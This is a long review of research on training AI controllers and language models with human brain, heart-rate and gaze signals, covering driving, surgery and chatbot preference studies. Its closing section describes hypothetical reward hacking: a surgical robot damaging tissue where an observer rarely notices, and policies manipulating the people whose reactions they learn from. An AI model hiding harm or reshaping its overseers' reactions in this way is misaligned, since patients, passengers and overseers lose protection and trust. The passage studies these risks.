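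The driving study by Zhuang and colleagues tests more directly whether brain responses can train a controller. They recruited 32 people and analysed data from 20, because the other 12 got motion sickness from the virtual-reality headset or were not engaged enough in the driving.

Participants followed a car that travelled at up to 29 km/h and braked without warning, four to seven seconds after the previous event. The researchers told them that another car was close behind, which discouraged them from leaving a large gap. In two control sessions, an AI system worked the pedals and participants only steered.

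The P3 was much larger when participants had to brake for themselves. It also tended to peak later when they braked later, although this was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). *Passenger hazard perception based on EEG signals for highly automated driving vehicles* (2024) reports that a passenger showed a P3 when another car cut in but not when the car ahead stayed in its lane.

Zhuang and colleagues turned these responses into a reward in four steps:

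1. They labelled the EEG response to each braking event as strong or weak. The dividing line was 1.7 microvolts, which they chose so that half the examples fell on each side.
2. They trained a small network to predict the label from a short sequence of images in which each pixel was marked as car, road or another category. It was right 82% of the time.
3. They subtracted the network's prediction from the car's reward, as in the formula given earlier. The car also lost 100 points for a collision and one for standing still, and earned points for staying one to two seconds behind the car ahead.
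4. They tested the finished policy in a different simulated town.

The paper's supplement gives good evidence that the network learned something about brain responses. In recordings it had not trained on, the examples for which it predicted a strong response showed a clear P3, while those for which it predicted a weak one showed little or none. But Zhuang and colleagues divided the examples between training and testing at random instead of by driver, so the network had probably trained on other examples from the same people. Its accuracy might be lower for a new driver.

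The table shows average driving scores out of 100, based on route completion and collisions, and their reported spread. The researchers trained each method five times from different random starting points.

| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the brain term | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Behaviour cloning | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with human guidance | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
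| Reinforcement learning with a safety constraint | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Reward learned from people's choices of clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The brain-based reward had the highest average in both situations, but many of the differences are uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, its lead over cloning in emergency braking is only about 1.3 times the standard error and could easily be due to chance. Its lead over the reward learned from clips could also easily be due to chance in both situations. Its leads over cloning in left turns and over ordinary reinforcement learning in emergency braking are clear.

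One of the standard deviations also looks wrong. The brain-based policy completed 85 ± 43% of the route in emergency braking, but scores between 0 and 100 with an average of 85 can't have one as large as 43.

### Whether the car needed the EEG

Even the clear advantage over cloning doesn't show that the brain signal taught the car something the drivers' actions left out, because practice and crash penalties could explain much of the difference. The reinforcement learner could practise and received a penalty whenever it crashed, while Zhuang and colleagues describe no collision penalty for the cloned policy.

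Ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison because it also involved practice and penalties. Adding the brain term raised the emergency-braking score from 16 to 79, so the term probably helped there. But the ordinary learner did so badly that it may only have needed more frequent guidance, which almost any sensible warning of danger might have provided.

The obvious control is a plain hazard label. For example, the researchers could have trained the same network to recognise scenes in which a collision was less than two seconds away, and subtracted its output from the reward instead. This would have taken little extra work, since they already calculated the time to collision and trained their policy to predict it. They could also have shuffled the EEG labels among the braking events as another useful control.

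The paper and its supplement report neither control. The supplement tests changes to the network's design, such as giving it one image instead of several, but not to the source of its labels. So the results can't show whether the car benefited from the drivers' brain responses or from having a hazard detector of any kind.

The network may be acting as a hazard detector. A short gap to the car ahead could strengthen a driver's response, and the network could recognise that gap in the images. Zhuang and colleagues found that their policy attended more to other cars than the alternatives did, but a policy trained with a plain hazard label might do the same. Researchers can also build caution into a car without recording anyone. NTU's *'Fearful' self-driving cars are safer on the road* (2024) describes a model that calculates its "fear" from uncertainty and the bad outcomes it predicts.

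The brain-based reward was also limited because the researchers took its labels from moments when the lead car braked, but applied the predictor to every scene the learning car encountered, including those without a braking car. They also say the predictor is specific to one kind of situation. It is unclear which events they used to label brain responses for left turns.

Their comparison with people's choices is more useful, because the two reward models were trained under the same conditions. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips, which took about ten hours. The 20 participants' braking sessions lasted about eight hours, not counting the time spent fitting electrodes or the 12 people whose data the researchers discarded. EEG therefore did not clearly save time, and there were too few training runs to tell whether it worked better.

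The experiment also does not test expertise, since the participants were ordinary drivers. A useful next step would be to record professional drivers reacting to the same braking events and see whether a reward trained on their EEG produces a better policy.

### What makes the heart race

A penalty on arousal is meant to discourage danger, but effort can also cause arousal. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, the lead car braked in both kinds of session, yet the P3 was larger when participants had to respond. A policy that avoids strong responses might learn to avoid situations that demand skill, even if a good driver could handle them safely. Surprising events unrelated to the task can also produce a P3-like response, so a flashing billboard might count as a hazard.

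Excitement can look much like fear in bodily signals. *Play with Emotion* (2022) presents agents for a rally-driving game that earn rewards for matching human patterns of arousal. Those agents seek the arousal that McDuff and Kapoor's car learned to avoid. Whether arousal should count for or against an action depends on the task and can't be determined from the signal alone.

Heart rate is particularly hard to interpret because two branches of the nervous system control it, one that speeds it up and one that slows it down. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* notes that skin conductance depends only on the branch that speeds up the heart. The two measures can therefore respond differently to the same event.

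Expecting danger can slow the heart. In *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* (Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro, 2023), 36 people drove in a simulator where a car sometimes approached on the wrong side of the road, in some cases after a warning message on a phone. Heart rate fell for a few seconds after the warning, as the drivers prepared, and rose after the car appeared. A reward that treated a low heart rate as a sign of safety would therefore favour the moments when these drivers expected danger.

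The rise in heart rate was also small, peaking only about three beats a minute higher when the oncoming car was unexpected than when the drivers had been warned. Heart rate fluctuated even on drives without hazards, probably because of bends in the road. A network trained on such data could learn to penalise bends.

Learning a skill can also change the signal. Gerdes had treated a rise in theta waves relative to alpha waves as a sign of mental workload. But in the University of Essex study, theta waves grew stronger as drivers' lap times improved, and the researchers interpret this increase as a sign of greater focus. A reward that penalised strong theta waves could therefore penalise skilled driving.

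### Calm experts and alert experts

An expert might show less arousal than a novice because the situation is under control. Kerautret and colleagues found some support for this. Drivers with more than ten years' experience reported less stress than the others, although their peak heart rates did not differ significantly.

Measurements of sweating often show the opposite. Chirles, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Skin Conductance Responses of Learner and Licensed Drivers*, showed 38 young people clips of real driving. Licensed drivers had a skin response to 35% of the clips with hazards, compared with 24% for learners, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). Chirles and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced drivers were twice as likely as novices to respond to a hazard. *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard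 Anticipation* describes another experiment, in which police drivers responded more often than both novices and ordinary drivers with similar experience.

These findings may be compatible. An experienced driver could notice more hazards, and so react more often, but feel less stressed because they know what to do. People watching clips don't have to control a car, so those experiments can measure whether they recognise a hazard but not how calmly they would deal with it.

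More frequent reactions would be useful for training only if they distinguished hazards from routine events. Across both groups in Chirles and colleagues' study, people responded to 29% of the hazard clips and 24% of the routine ones, a difference that was not significant. The study used equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of responses were to hazard clips.

Even a perfectly reliable measure of felt danger would depend on the driver's ability. A champion may stay calm in a fast, slippery bend because they can regain control if the car slides. A car that learned from the champion's pulse that the bend was safe, but not how to recover from a slide, could take the bend at the same speed and crash.

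## Brain activity as a teacher for a model's internal representations

A driver's pulse provides only one number at a time. It may show that a bend felt dangerous, but not how the driver perceived it. An EEG cap or brain scanner records dozens or thousands of numbers at once, and some researchers use the whole pattern as a training target. The network learns its task while also learning to organise its internal activity like the recorded brain's.

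The method borrows from distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a large "teacher" network by copying its internal activity as well as its answers. A brain is harder to use as the teacher because its responses are noisy and researchers have them only for what the person saw while wearing the electrodes. Researchers can run a teacher network on any picture, as often as they like, and get the same response each time.

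### Neurons that follow a changing target

Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, add a second term to the ordinary training loss:

L = (1 − α) · L_task + α · L_transfer

L_task measures the network's mistakes at the task, and L_transfer measures how poorly its internal activity matches the brain's. The comparison model was trained in the ordinary way, with α = 0.

Their first recordings came from six people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains before surgery. In 17 sessions, the patients watched a series of pictures and had to accept two targets in alternation, first one and then the other, while rejecting everything else. The electrodes recorded 371 single neurons, mostly in the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, which support memory and the control of behaviour. Training had four steps:

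1. Compress the activity of each session's neurons into seven numbers per moment. One session had only seven neurons, which set the limit.
2. Show the network the same pictures in the same order, and have it accept or reject each one.
3. Route its decision through a layer of seven numbers, and compare these with the brain's seven.
4. Adjust the network to reduce both parts of the loss.

The comparison is contrastive. For each example i, the transfer loss is

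Lᵢ = −log [exp(Sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ)]

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the brain's activity for example i and the network's activity for example j. With three examples, the loss is about 1.10 if the brain's pattern resembles all three of the network's patterns equally. It falls to about 0.17 if the matching pair scores 3 and the other two score 1 and 0.

The researchers trained the network on the 6,800 steps the patients had seen and tested it on 26,000 new steps generated by a program. Over ten training runs, its average accuracy was 98.7% with α = 0.02, compared with 96.7% without brain data, so it made about 60% fewer mistakes. It also approached its final accuracy sooner at every weight tested. When the researchers replaced the brain data with random noise, the network did worse than when it trained on the steps alone.

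Random noise is a weak control, though, because it has no structure. The compression step used the time within each trial as a label, so the seven numbers partly reflect how much time has passed. A smooth timing signal might help a network learn sequences even if a program generated it instead of a brain. Swapping the recordings between pictures while keeping their timing would test this. Aquino and colleagues accept that structured noise could explain part of the gain and suggest similar tests.

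The task also has a very simple rule. The shortage of training examples was artificial, because the program that produced the test could have produced thousands of extra training steps for far less than it cost to record neurons. The experiment is still good evidence that brain data can help when training examples are scarce.

### Rebuilding pictures of a road

In the driving experiment, nine people with driving experience wore 64-electrode EEG caps and steered through a virtual city in fog of varying thickness. They lost part of their bonus when they crashed. The recordings provided 133,120 video frames at eight frames a second, or about 4.6 hours in total.

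The network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It learned to rebuild 12,000 street scenes from the CARLA simulator. For each frame the drivers had seen, the transfer loss pulled the network's 64 numbers towards the voltages at the 64 electrodes.

On 2,000 other CARLA scenes, the average error was 0.071 with α = 0.1, 11% lower than the 0.080 without brain data. Seven of the ten weights tested gave a significant improvement, and random noise again did worse than EEG. The researchers left out five of the 110 training runs because the error diverged.

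The network's design comes from a system that passes the compressed image to a driving policy, but the experiment only reconstructed images and never used the network to drive. Image quality is a poor guide to driving performance. In these 160-by-80-pixel images, a pedestrian five pixels wide and 15 tall fills about 0.6% of the picture, so a network could erase the pedestrian with hardly any penalty.

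The voltages may also have given the network little information about what the drivers perceived. The researchers' description suggests that they paired each frame with the voltage at that same moment. If so, the voltage was recorded before most of the brain's response to anything new in the frame, including the P3.

### Speech models tuned on brain scans

Research on speech offers better evidence that brain data can improve a large pretrained model. The *NeuroAI for AI Safety* roadmap by Mineault and colleagues reports that Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The tuned models relied less on low-level sound features and did better on tasks such as recognising speech and identifying sentence types. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), brain-tuning also reduced the data a speech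 model needed and helped it generalise better.

These gains are more useful than a closer match to the brain, because they appear in tasks the models have to perform anyway. But almost every adult is an expert listener, so the experiment didn't need people with a rare skill. It also didn't involve choosing an action under pressure.

### What Donoso proposes and what others have tested

Donoso wants to extend this kind of training to general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text and on people's ratings, both end products of thought. Donoso argues that brain recordings could also reveal how confident people were, how much effort they made and which alternatives they considered.

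The paper contains no experiment. It matches four weaknesses of current models with brain regions that might help, and cites earlier research on much smaller problems.

| Weakness | Brain signals that might help | Closest research Donoso cites |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile perception | Vision, hearing and touch | Image and audio models guided by EEG or fMRI |
| Imperfect match with human values | Reward, value and confidence | Robots trained on error and reward signals from EEG |
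| Limited reasoning and planning | Control of attention and switching between rules | The memory task of Aquino and colleagues |
| Shallow concepts | Language and understanding of other people | Language and speech models aligned with brain scans |

Donoso offers two methods as frameworks for future experiments. In "reinforcement learning from human brain", annotators' brains are recorded while they judge a model's answers. The model then learns to maximise the expected value of

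r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here r is the usual score for answer y to prompt x, and B is a number derived from brain regions that respond to value. The last term discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier version, π_ref.

Suppose one answer has r = 1.0 and B = 0.2, and another has r = 0.9 and B = 0.6. Ignoring the last term, α = 0.5 gives totals of 1.1 and 1.2, so the brain signal reverses the ranking. The reversal is an improvement only if the brain signal reflects the annotator's considered view better than the rating does. A funny but wrong answer might well produce a stronger reward response than a dull, correct one.

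The other method, "chain of thought from human brain", would penalise a step in a model's reasoning if brain signals suggested that a person following the step found it unreliable. Donoso points out that people can spend hours or days on a hard problem, while scans cover much shorter periods, so signals recorded during short puzzles may not apply to longer problems.

Both methods reduce the brain recording to a single number, so they are closer to the rewards based on error responses than to Brain2Model. Donoso also suggests predicting the brain signal from the text instead of measuring it each time. This would have the same limitation as the predicted brain responses in Zhuang and colleagues' car.

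### How much recording it would take

Mineault and colleagues base their case on process supervision, which trains a model on the steps that lead to an answer as well as on the answer. Process supervision has improved language models' mathematical reasoning, where people can write the steps down. In their roadmap, they suggest that brain data could do the same for skills people find hard to explain or demonstrate, such as avoiding an accident while driving.

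The roadmap estimates that improving on existing large models would take at least tens of hours of recordings from each person, and ideally hundreds. It favours recording a few people for a long time, because finding the relationship between one person's noisy brain recordings and a network takes a lot of data. The drivers in Brain2Model provided about half an hour each on average.

According to the roadmap, brain data would be worth collecting if people's behaviour can't reveal the information, or if brain recordings provide more information for the money. To assess the second possibility, the roadmap compares how fast different methods transmit information. The last column of the table below shows how long each method would take to transmit as much information as an hour of speech.

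| Source | Bits per second | Time to match an hour of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 1 hour |
| Electrodes inside the skull, decoding speech | 13.3 | 2.9 hours |
| fMRI, decoding text | 6.95 | 5.6 hours |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.31 | 30 hours |
| fNIRS, choosing among three options | 0.078 | 500 hours |

Some EEG systems reach almost 17 bits a second by having people look at flickering symbols, but the roadmap describes this as less relevant to training AI.

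Even the lower figures are probably too optimistic for recording expertise. They mostly come from tasks in which researchers knew what the person was trying to say or had seen, so they could check the decoder's output. Researchers have no such check for a surgeon's unspoken doubt about a piece of tissue, and they don't know how many bits a second a scanner could extract about it. Only such unspoken information would justify using a scanner instead of asking the surgeon to talk.

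According to the roadmap, the main bottlenecks are noise and cost. An fMRI scanner needs its own room, technicians and refrigerants, while researchers can collect behavioural data from thousands of people online. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) adds that the largest brain datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well, while studies of abilities such as monitoring one's own mistakes are usually small and short. The roadmap cites only one attempt to fine-tune language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions, which found no benefit.

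### Players in the scanner

Video games are a practical way to study skilled action in a scanner, because people can play while lying still. The Courtois NeuroMod project in Montreal, which scans a few people for many hours, has collected data from people playing the ninja game *Shinobi III*. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks To Imitate Human Behaviour In Shinobi III* (2023) used the project's behavioural data to train agents to play like the participants.

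In another Montreal study, *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, five people played *Super Mario Bros* in an fMRI scanner for about 15 hours each. The researchers trained one network to copy the players' actions and another by reinforcement learning. They then used each network's internal activity to predict the players' brain activity.

An untrained network explained about 6–7% of the variation in the scans. Learning to play or to imitate added only one or two percentage points, so most of the prediction probably came from what was on the screen. All the networks predicted brain activity poorly on levels kept out of training, including the untrained one, which had never seen any level. One of the study's reviewers therefore suspected that the statistical model linking the networks to the scans was partly at fault.

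The playing networks learned from actions or game scores, and the study used the brain scans only to evaluate them, so it couldn't show whether brain data improves play. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on brain recordings from games. The two 2026 game studies discussed below used brain scans only to test how well models predict brain activity.

### Similar representations and different choices

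*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to expect that a closer match to the brain won't always improve play. The researchers had eight language models play text versions of the same unfamiliar games that 32 people had learned in an fMRI scanner. They then compared seven of the models with scans from 21 of those people. Although the models had not been trained on the scans, their internal activity predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than did that of reinforcement-learning agents trained on the games themselves.

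A medium-sized Qwen model predicted brain activity best, while the much larger DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people in how quickly it worked out new levels. EMPA, a program that reasons explicitly about a game's rules, solved 64% of levels, almost the same as the best language model's 65%. Its representation of those rules predicted brain activity far less well, though the researchers tested only that part of the program against brain activity.

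The models also made different choices from people after winning a level. People needed a median of 32 steps to win it again, compared with 45 to 88 for the language models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one. This was common among the smaller Qwen models and almost absent from the DeepSeek models.

Giving the models 90% less game history hardly changed how well they predicted brain activity. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects how a model represents the current state of the game, not how it plans or learns. The match was also weak in absolute terms. The highest correlations were about 0.10, or 1% of the variation, although noise in the scans would limit any model's score.

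Prediction scores can also hide differences that matter for action. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of people playing Atari-style games. Training a model to act changed how its representations related to brain areas associated with action, but the overall accuracy of its predictions did not reveal this change.

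A policy can be divided into two stages. The first turns the situation x into an internal representation h, and the second chooses an action from h. The transfer loss in Brain2Model acts directly only on the first stage. Two surgeons may both be 80% sure that they are looking at the cystic duct, but one cuts it while the other orders an X-ray. A model could match both surgeons' representations perfectly without learning which action to choose.

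An imperfect match may also leave out the detail that matters most. Suppose a driver's brain represents a scene with 100 numbers that vary equally and independently, and one of them indicates whether a pedestrian is present. A network that copied only the other 99 would reproduce 99% of the variation but miss the pedestrian.

This objection is strongest against the claim that brain data can convey an expert's values. It is weaker against using brain data to speed up learning, because in Brain2Model the network still learns which action is right from the task loss. The brain recording only has to help the network find useful features.

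### Whether models need the help

AI models have also improved greatly without brain recordings. According to *Cognitive Dark Matter*, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person four minutes, while Anthropic's Mythos had the same success rate on tasks that take 16 hours.

The paper replies that models still differ from people. It divides the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant throughout a task, the ratio would be about 0.32 (log 0.8 divided by log 0.5). It has stayed near 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, while for people it is 0.04. The paper attributes people's advantage largely to noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

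Recordings of people catching their mistakes might help a model learn to do the same, but the paper acknowledges that large datasets of this kind don't exist yet. Meanwhile, models can now finish much longer tasks because they make fewer errors at each step, and this improvement may matter more to users than the shape of the curve.

Data efficiency is a better argument for brain data in fields such as surgery, where a rare complication may appear in only a few recordings. Brain2Model and the speech experiments make this plausible. But the advantage is likely to shrink as demonstrations accumulate, and nobody has yet shown it for a controller that steers a car or handles tissue.

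The remaining argument for training on brain data is robustness. *Cognitive Dark Matter* cites several studies in which training on neural data made models harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to their input. Simpler human data can have a similar effect. The 2024 roadmap describes vision models that became more resistant to such changes after training on records of which parts of images people had clicked as important. Other models generalised better after training on people's judgements of which pictures were most alike. Any test of brain data for robustness should include these methods as controls, since they don't require a brain scanner.

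## Whether these signals carry an expert's values

An expert can look at an outcome, react to it and estimate its probability without revealing how much they want to avoid it. Yet Donoso's proposal to train language models on brain activity related to reward assumes that this activity reflects what a person cares about. Research on error responses and bodily arousal often relies on a similar assumption.

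### Attention, reaction, judgement and value

Suppose a surgeon's pulse rises by 15 beats a minute before each of two cuts. In the first operation, the patient is bleeding heavily. Cutting near an artery carries a 5% risk of serious injury, but waiting carries a 30% risk of death. In the second, the patient is stable and the surgeon is about to cut a duct without confirming which duct it is. This cut also carries a 5% risk of serious injury, but a ten-minute X-ray would reduce that risk to 1%.

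| | Justified cut | Unjustified cut |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: what the surgeon takes in | The artery | The duct |
| Reaction: how the body responds | Pulse rises | Pulse rises |
| Judgement: how the surgeon assesses the situation | Waiting is more dangerous than cutting | This is probably the right duct |
| Value: how the surgeon ranks outcomes | Survival matters more than avoiding an injury | Unclear |

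The surgeon's pulse may reflect the 5% risk, which is the same in both operations. The operations differ in the alternatives the surgeon turned down, and the body may not react to those. A controller penalised whenever the pulse rose would receive the same penalty for both cuts, and could learn to leave the first patient bleeding.

The last entry in the table is unclear because the second cut has two possible explanations. The surgeon may be overconfident about the duct, which is an error of judgement, or may know the risk and care more about saving ten minutes, which reflects their values. A developer would need to correct these faults differently, but the surgeon's action and pulse are the same in both cases.

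### Goals and planning errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this ambiguity affects any attempt to work out a person's goals from behaviour alone. It describes a person as a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into a policy π, giving p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation is not enough to work out R.

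Take a surgeon who cuts when an X-ray has confirmed the duct and orders an X-ray when none has. At least four explanations fit:

| What the surgeon wants | How the surgeon plans |
|---|---|
| To keep the patient safe | Chooses the best action for that goal |
| To harm the patient | Chooses the worst action for that goal |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| To perform exactly these actions | Does whatever scores highest at that moment |

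The second explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts the same choices as the first. Suppose the duct is unconfirmed, and the safety goal scores the X-ray +1 and the cut −1. A good planner picks the higher score, so it chooses the X-ray. If both signs are reversed and the planner picks the lower score, it still chooses the X-ray. Watching more operations doesn't help tell the two explanations apart, because the same reversal works in all of them.

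*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such sets of preferences "prediction-identical". Someone who only wants to predict the surgeon's behavior can use any of them. But a machine that adopted the second goal and planned well would harm patients.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program that already predicts the surgeon's actions needs only a few extra lines to express the third or fourth explanation. Turning the first explanation into the second takes little more than two minus signs. A realistic account is probably longer than the third and fourth, because it has to specify the surgeon's biases and how strong they are. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with informal arguments, not a proof.

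Behaviour cloning copies the surgeon's actions, so it doesn't need to separate goals from planning errors. That separation becomes necessary when a developer wants the machine to outperform the surgeon or handle situations that the recordings don't cover. These are two of the main reasons for recording internal signals.

### Whether a brain signal breaks the tie

The proof covers only what people do, so a recording of what happens inside them could in principle provide the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and infer from his confident play that he has the better hand. She would stay in either way. Anyone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour,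 and whether she stayed in expecting to win or to lose.

Inspecting an expert's reasoning only works if the inspector knows what each part of it represents. A programmer can name a variable "probability of winning", but brain activity has no labels until researchers supply them to train a decoder, and they have to decide what counts as approval or error. If they swapped those two labels, the decoder would fit the recordings just as well but would label approval as error.

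The labels used to train a decoder also limit what it can reveal about values. Vukelić and colleagues' decoder was trained on labels from a route-planning program, so it could not show whether the participant would have preferred another route.

People's own opinions make better labels, but they are most reliable in easy cases. When Zhang and colleagues decoded satisfaction with AI-generated images, they had participants rate each image twice and discarded trials with inconsistent ratings. This made the training data cleaner but also removed the cases in which people were unsure, where an expert's values may matter most.

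When Zhang and colleagues used their EEG decoder with OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, people found 65% of the first attempts satisfactory, and 92% of the images after a language model had made up to five revisions. But they compared revised images with first attempts, so the revisions alone may explain the whole improvement. They could have measured what the EEG contributed by also triggering the same number of revisions at random.

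Mineault and colleagues hope that researchers can identify the brain's own reward functions. Developers could then give AI systems the useful ones and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking. They acknowledge that current methods for inferring the brain's objectives are ambiguous. In one study they cite, a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. A close match with brain activity therefore didn't show which objective, if either, the brain was pursuing.

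The best reply is that a weak assumption may be enough if there is independent evidence for it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that researchers could infer the rest from a few minimal assumptions and enough data. They point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

For example, researchers could assume that a surgeon who nicks an artery and immediately calls it a mistake did not want to nick it. Recordings of such accidents would show which brain response goes with an unwanted outcome. Researchers could then look for the same response in less obvious cases. The surgeon's words justify the assumption, so it doesn't depend on the decoder being right.

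This reply largely deals with the problem of reversed labels, but it is less convincing as a case for using the surgeon's response to measure how much they value one outcome over another. An unexpected minor bleed might provoke a stronger response than an expected nerve injury, even if the surgeon considers the nerve injury far worse. To justify using the response as a measure of value, researchers would need to show that it predicts the surgeon's considered choices in new cases better than the surgeon's past actions alone do.

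### Brain scans of moral judgement

One project tested whether brain scans could improve the moral judgement of language models. It appears to be the unsuccessful attempt that Mineault and colleagues mention in their roadmap. The team used existing fMRI recordings from MIT, made while people read short descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. A published version of the data had reduced each scan to 1,024 numbers, each summarising activity in one brain region.

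The team fine-tuned four language models of the BERT family, which are much smaller than current chatbots. It trained them to predict the brain activity from the descriptions and to answer questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of questions about whether everyday actions are morally acceptable. For comparison, the team trained the same models on ETHICS alone.

Adding the brain scans produced no consistent improvement. One model, BERT-large, improved by about 2.5% on the standard test and 1% on a harder one, but both gains were within the margin of error.

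The team also found that training had not made the models' internal activity more like the recorded brain activity. The models may therefore have learned little from the scans, in which case the experiment can't show whether brain data would help a model that did learn from it. The researchers call their attempt inconclusive and don't consider it strong evidence against using brain scans, though they say it made them more aware of the difficulty.

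The team wanted to know whether the brain scans added anything to the participants' ratings, but did not use the ratings as a control to test this. A rating records a person's moral judgement directly and costs almost nothing to collect, so scans would need to improve on it to be worth using.

### Gaze as a sign of approval

Gaze is much cheaper to record than brain activity, and several groups have used it to predict which chatbot responses people prefer. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) used networks trained on earlier eye-tracking recordings of people reading, rather than new ones, to predict how long a reader would look at each word. It then gave these predictions, along with the text, to a reward model that scores responses.

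The extra input helped the reward models identify which response people had preferred. On one dataset, accuracy rose from about 66% to 70–72% with the best settings for each model. On another, it rose from 53–55% to 59–62%.

However, this gaze, like the brain responses predicted for Zhuang and colleagues' car, came entirely from input the model already had. It may have helped by drawing attention to long or difficult words, which a program can identify without gaze data. A comparison model that received word length and frequency instead would test this, but the main comparison was with a model that had no extra input.

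Real gaze data also raise doubts about synthetic gaze data. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people reading and comparing chatbot responses. These readers spent slightly longer per word on responses that the dataset's original annotators had rejected. The difference remained when the researchers considered only responses on which the readers agreed, but it was not statistically significant in the synthetic gaze data for those responses.

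With pictures, by contrast, people looked longer at the option they preferred. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people chose between pairs of AI-generated images. They looked at the image they chose for an average of 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13. People may look longer at a word because it is hard to understand, but at a picture because it is appealing, so a reward model can't treat longer looking as approval in every task.

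The image study also found that people's gaze switched between the two images more often per second when they felt less confident, which their choices alone did not show. A classifier using only the number of switches distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. Developers could use this signal to give uncertain choices less weight. But participants also reported their confidence by pressing a key, which took very little effort and provided the labels for the classifier.

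Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) went further in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* and used gaze to train language models. Online workers compared chatbot responses while a webcam tracked their eyes and the website recorded their mouse movements. The researchers trained reward models to predict the workers' preferences from these recordings, then trained eight small language models to favour the responses that each reward model rated higher. Another AI model scored the results out of ten.

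| Source of preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' preferences | Average gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the responses | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and response length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements and response length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse movements and response length | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | Not applicable | 0.11 |

Gaze slightly improved the predictions, but adding it to the mouse data made the final language models worse. Chang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned from noise in the webcam recordings. The accuracy figures for gaze and mouse data may also be too high, because the researchers used the whole dataset to select the 50 most useful features before testing. Without this selection, accuracy with gaze and mouse data combined was 61%.

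Training gave more weight to the reward models' confident predictions, but it didn't weight the workers' answers by confidence. The poor result for stated preferences therefore doesn't mean that mouse movements reveal what people want better than their answers do.

The mouse data mainly seem to capture interest. People tended to prefer responses they had read further through, and they had to move the mouse to scroll through long ones. The researchers also offered topics that the workers were unlikely to know well. Someone who knows little about a topic may happily read an inaccurate answer to the end, while an expert might stop at the first error.

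### Training a policy to avoid a reaction

A signal that accurately reflects disapproval can become misleading once a policy trains on it. An observer's brain responds to a mistake only if the observer notices it, so the policy can reduce its penalties either by causing less harm or by making harm harder to notice.

Suppose a surgical robot loses 10 points whenever an observing surgeon reacts to damaged tissue, and 1 point for the extra time it takes to work carefully. If the surgeon notices 80% of the damage in the middle of the screen, the robot loses 8 points on average for careless work there, so it learns to be careful. If the surgeon notices only 5% of the damage at the edge of the screen, the robot loses half a point on average for careless work there, so it scores higher by continuing to damage that tissue. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the reward penalises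 only the damage that the surgeon notices.

When a network predicts people's reactions, the policy may also find situations that would alarm a person but that the network rates as calm. Zhuang and colleagues' simulated car lost points for collisions as well, which limits this risk for one kind of harm. But a programmer can't easily write such a penalty for every kind of harm, and the hope of avoiding that work is a major reason for using human reactions.

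A policy might also change the person who is reacting. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative adverts, then treats their purchases as evidence that they like the products. They show that a system trying to satisfy a person's inferred preferences can gain by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy. Similarly, a passenger absorbed in a film would react to fewer of a self-driving car's dangerous manoeuvres. A car trained on passengers' reactions could learn to drive less carefully when the screen was on, or to encourage passengers to use it.

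Collecting new reactions as the policy changes would expose some errors in a prediction network. Chang and colleagues' reward model requires this anyway, because it needs people's actual mouse movements for each new set of responses. But new reactions don't reveal damage that nobody notices, so researchers have to measure harm separately, for example by examining the tissue after the operation. They also have to keep these measurements out of the training reward, because otherwise the policy could learn to exploit gaps in those measurements too.

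### When experts disagree

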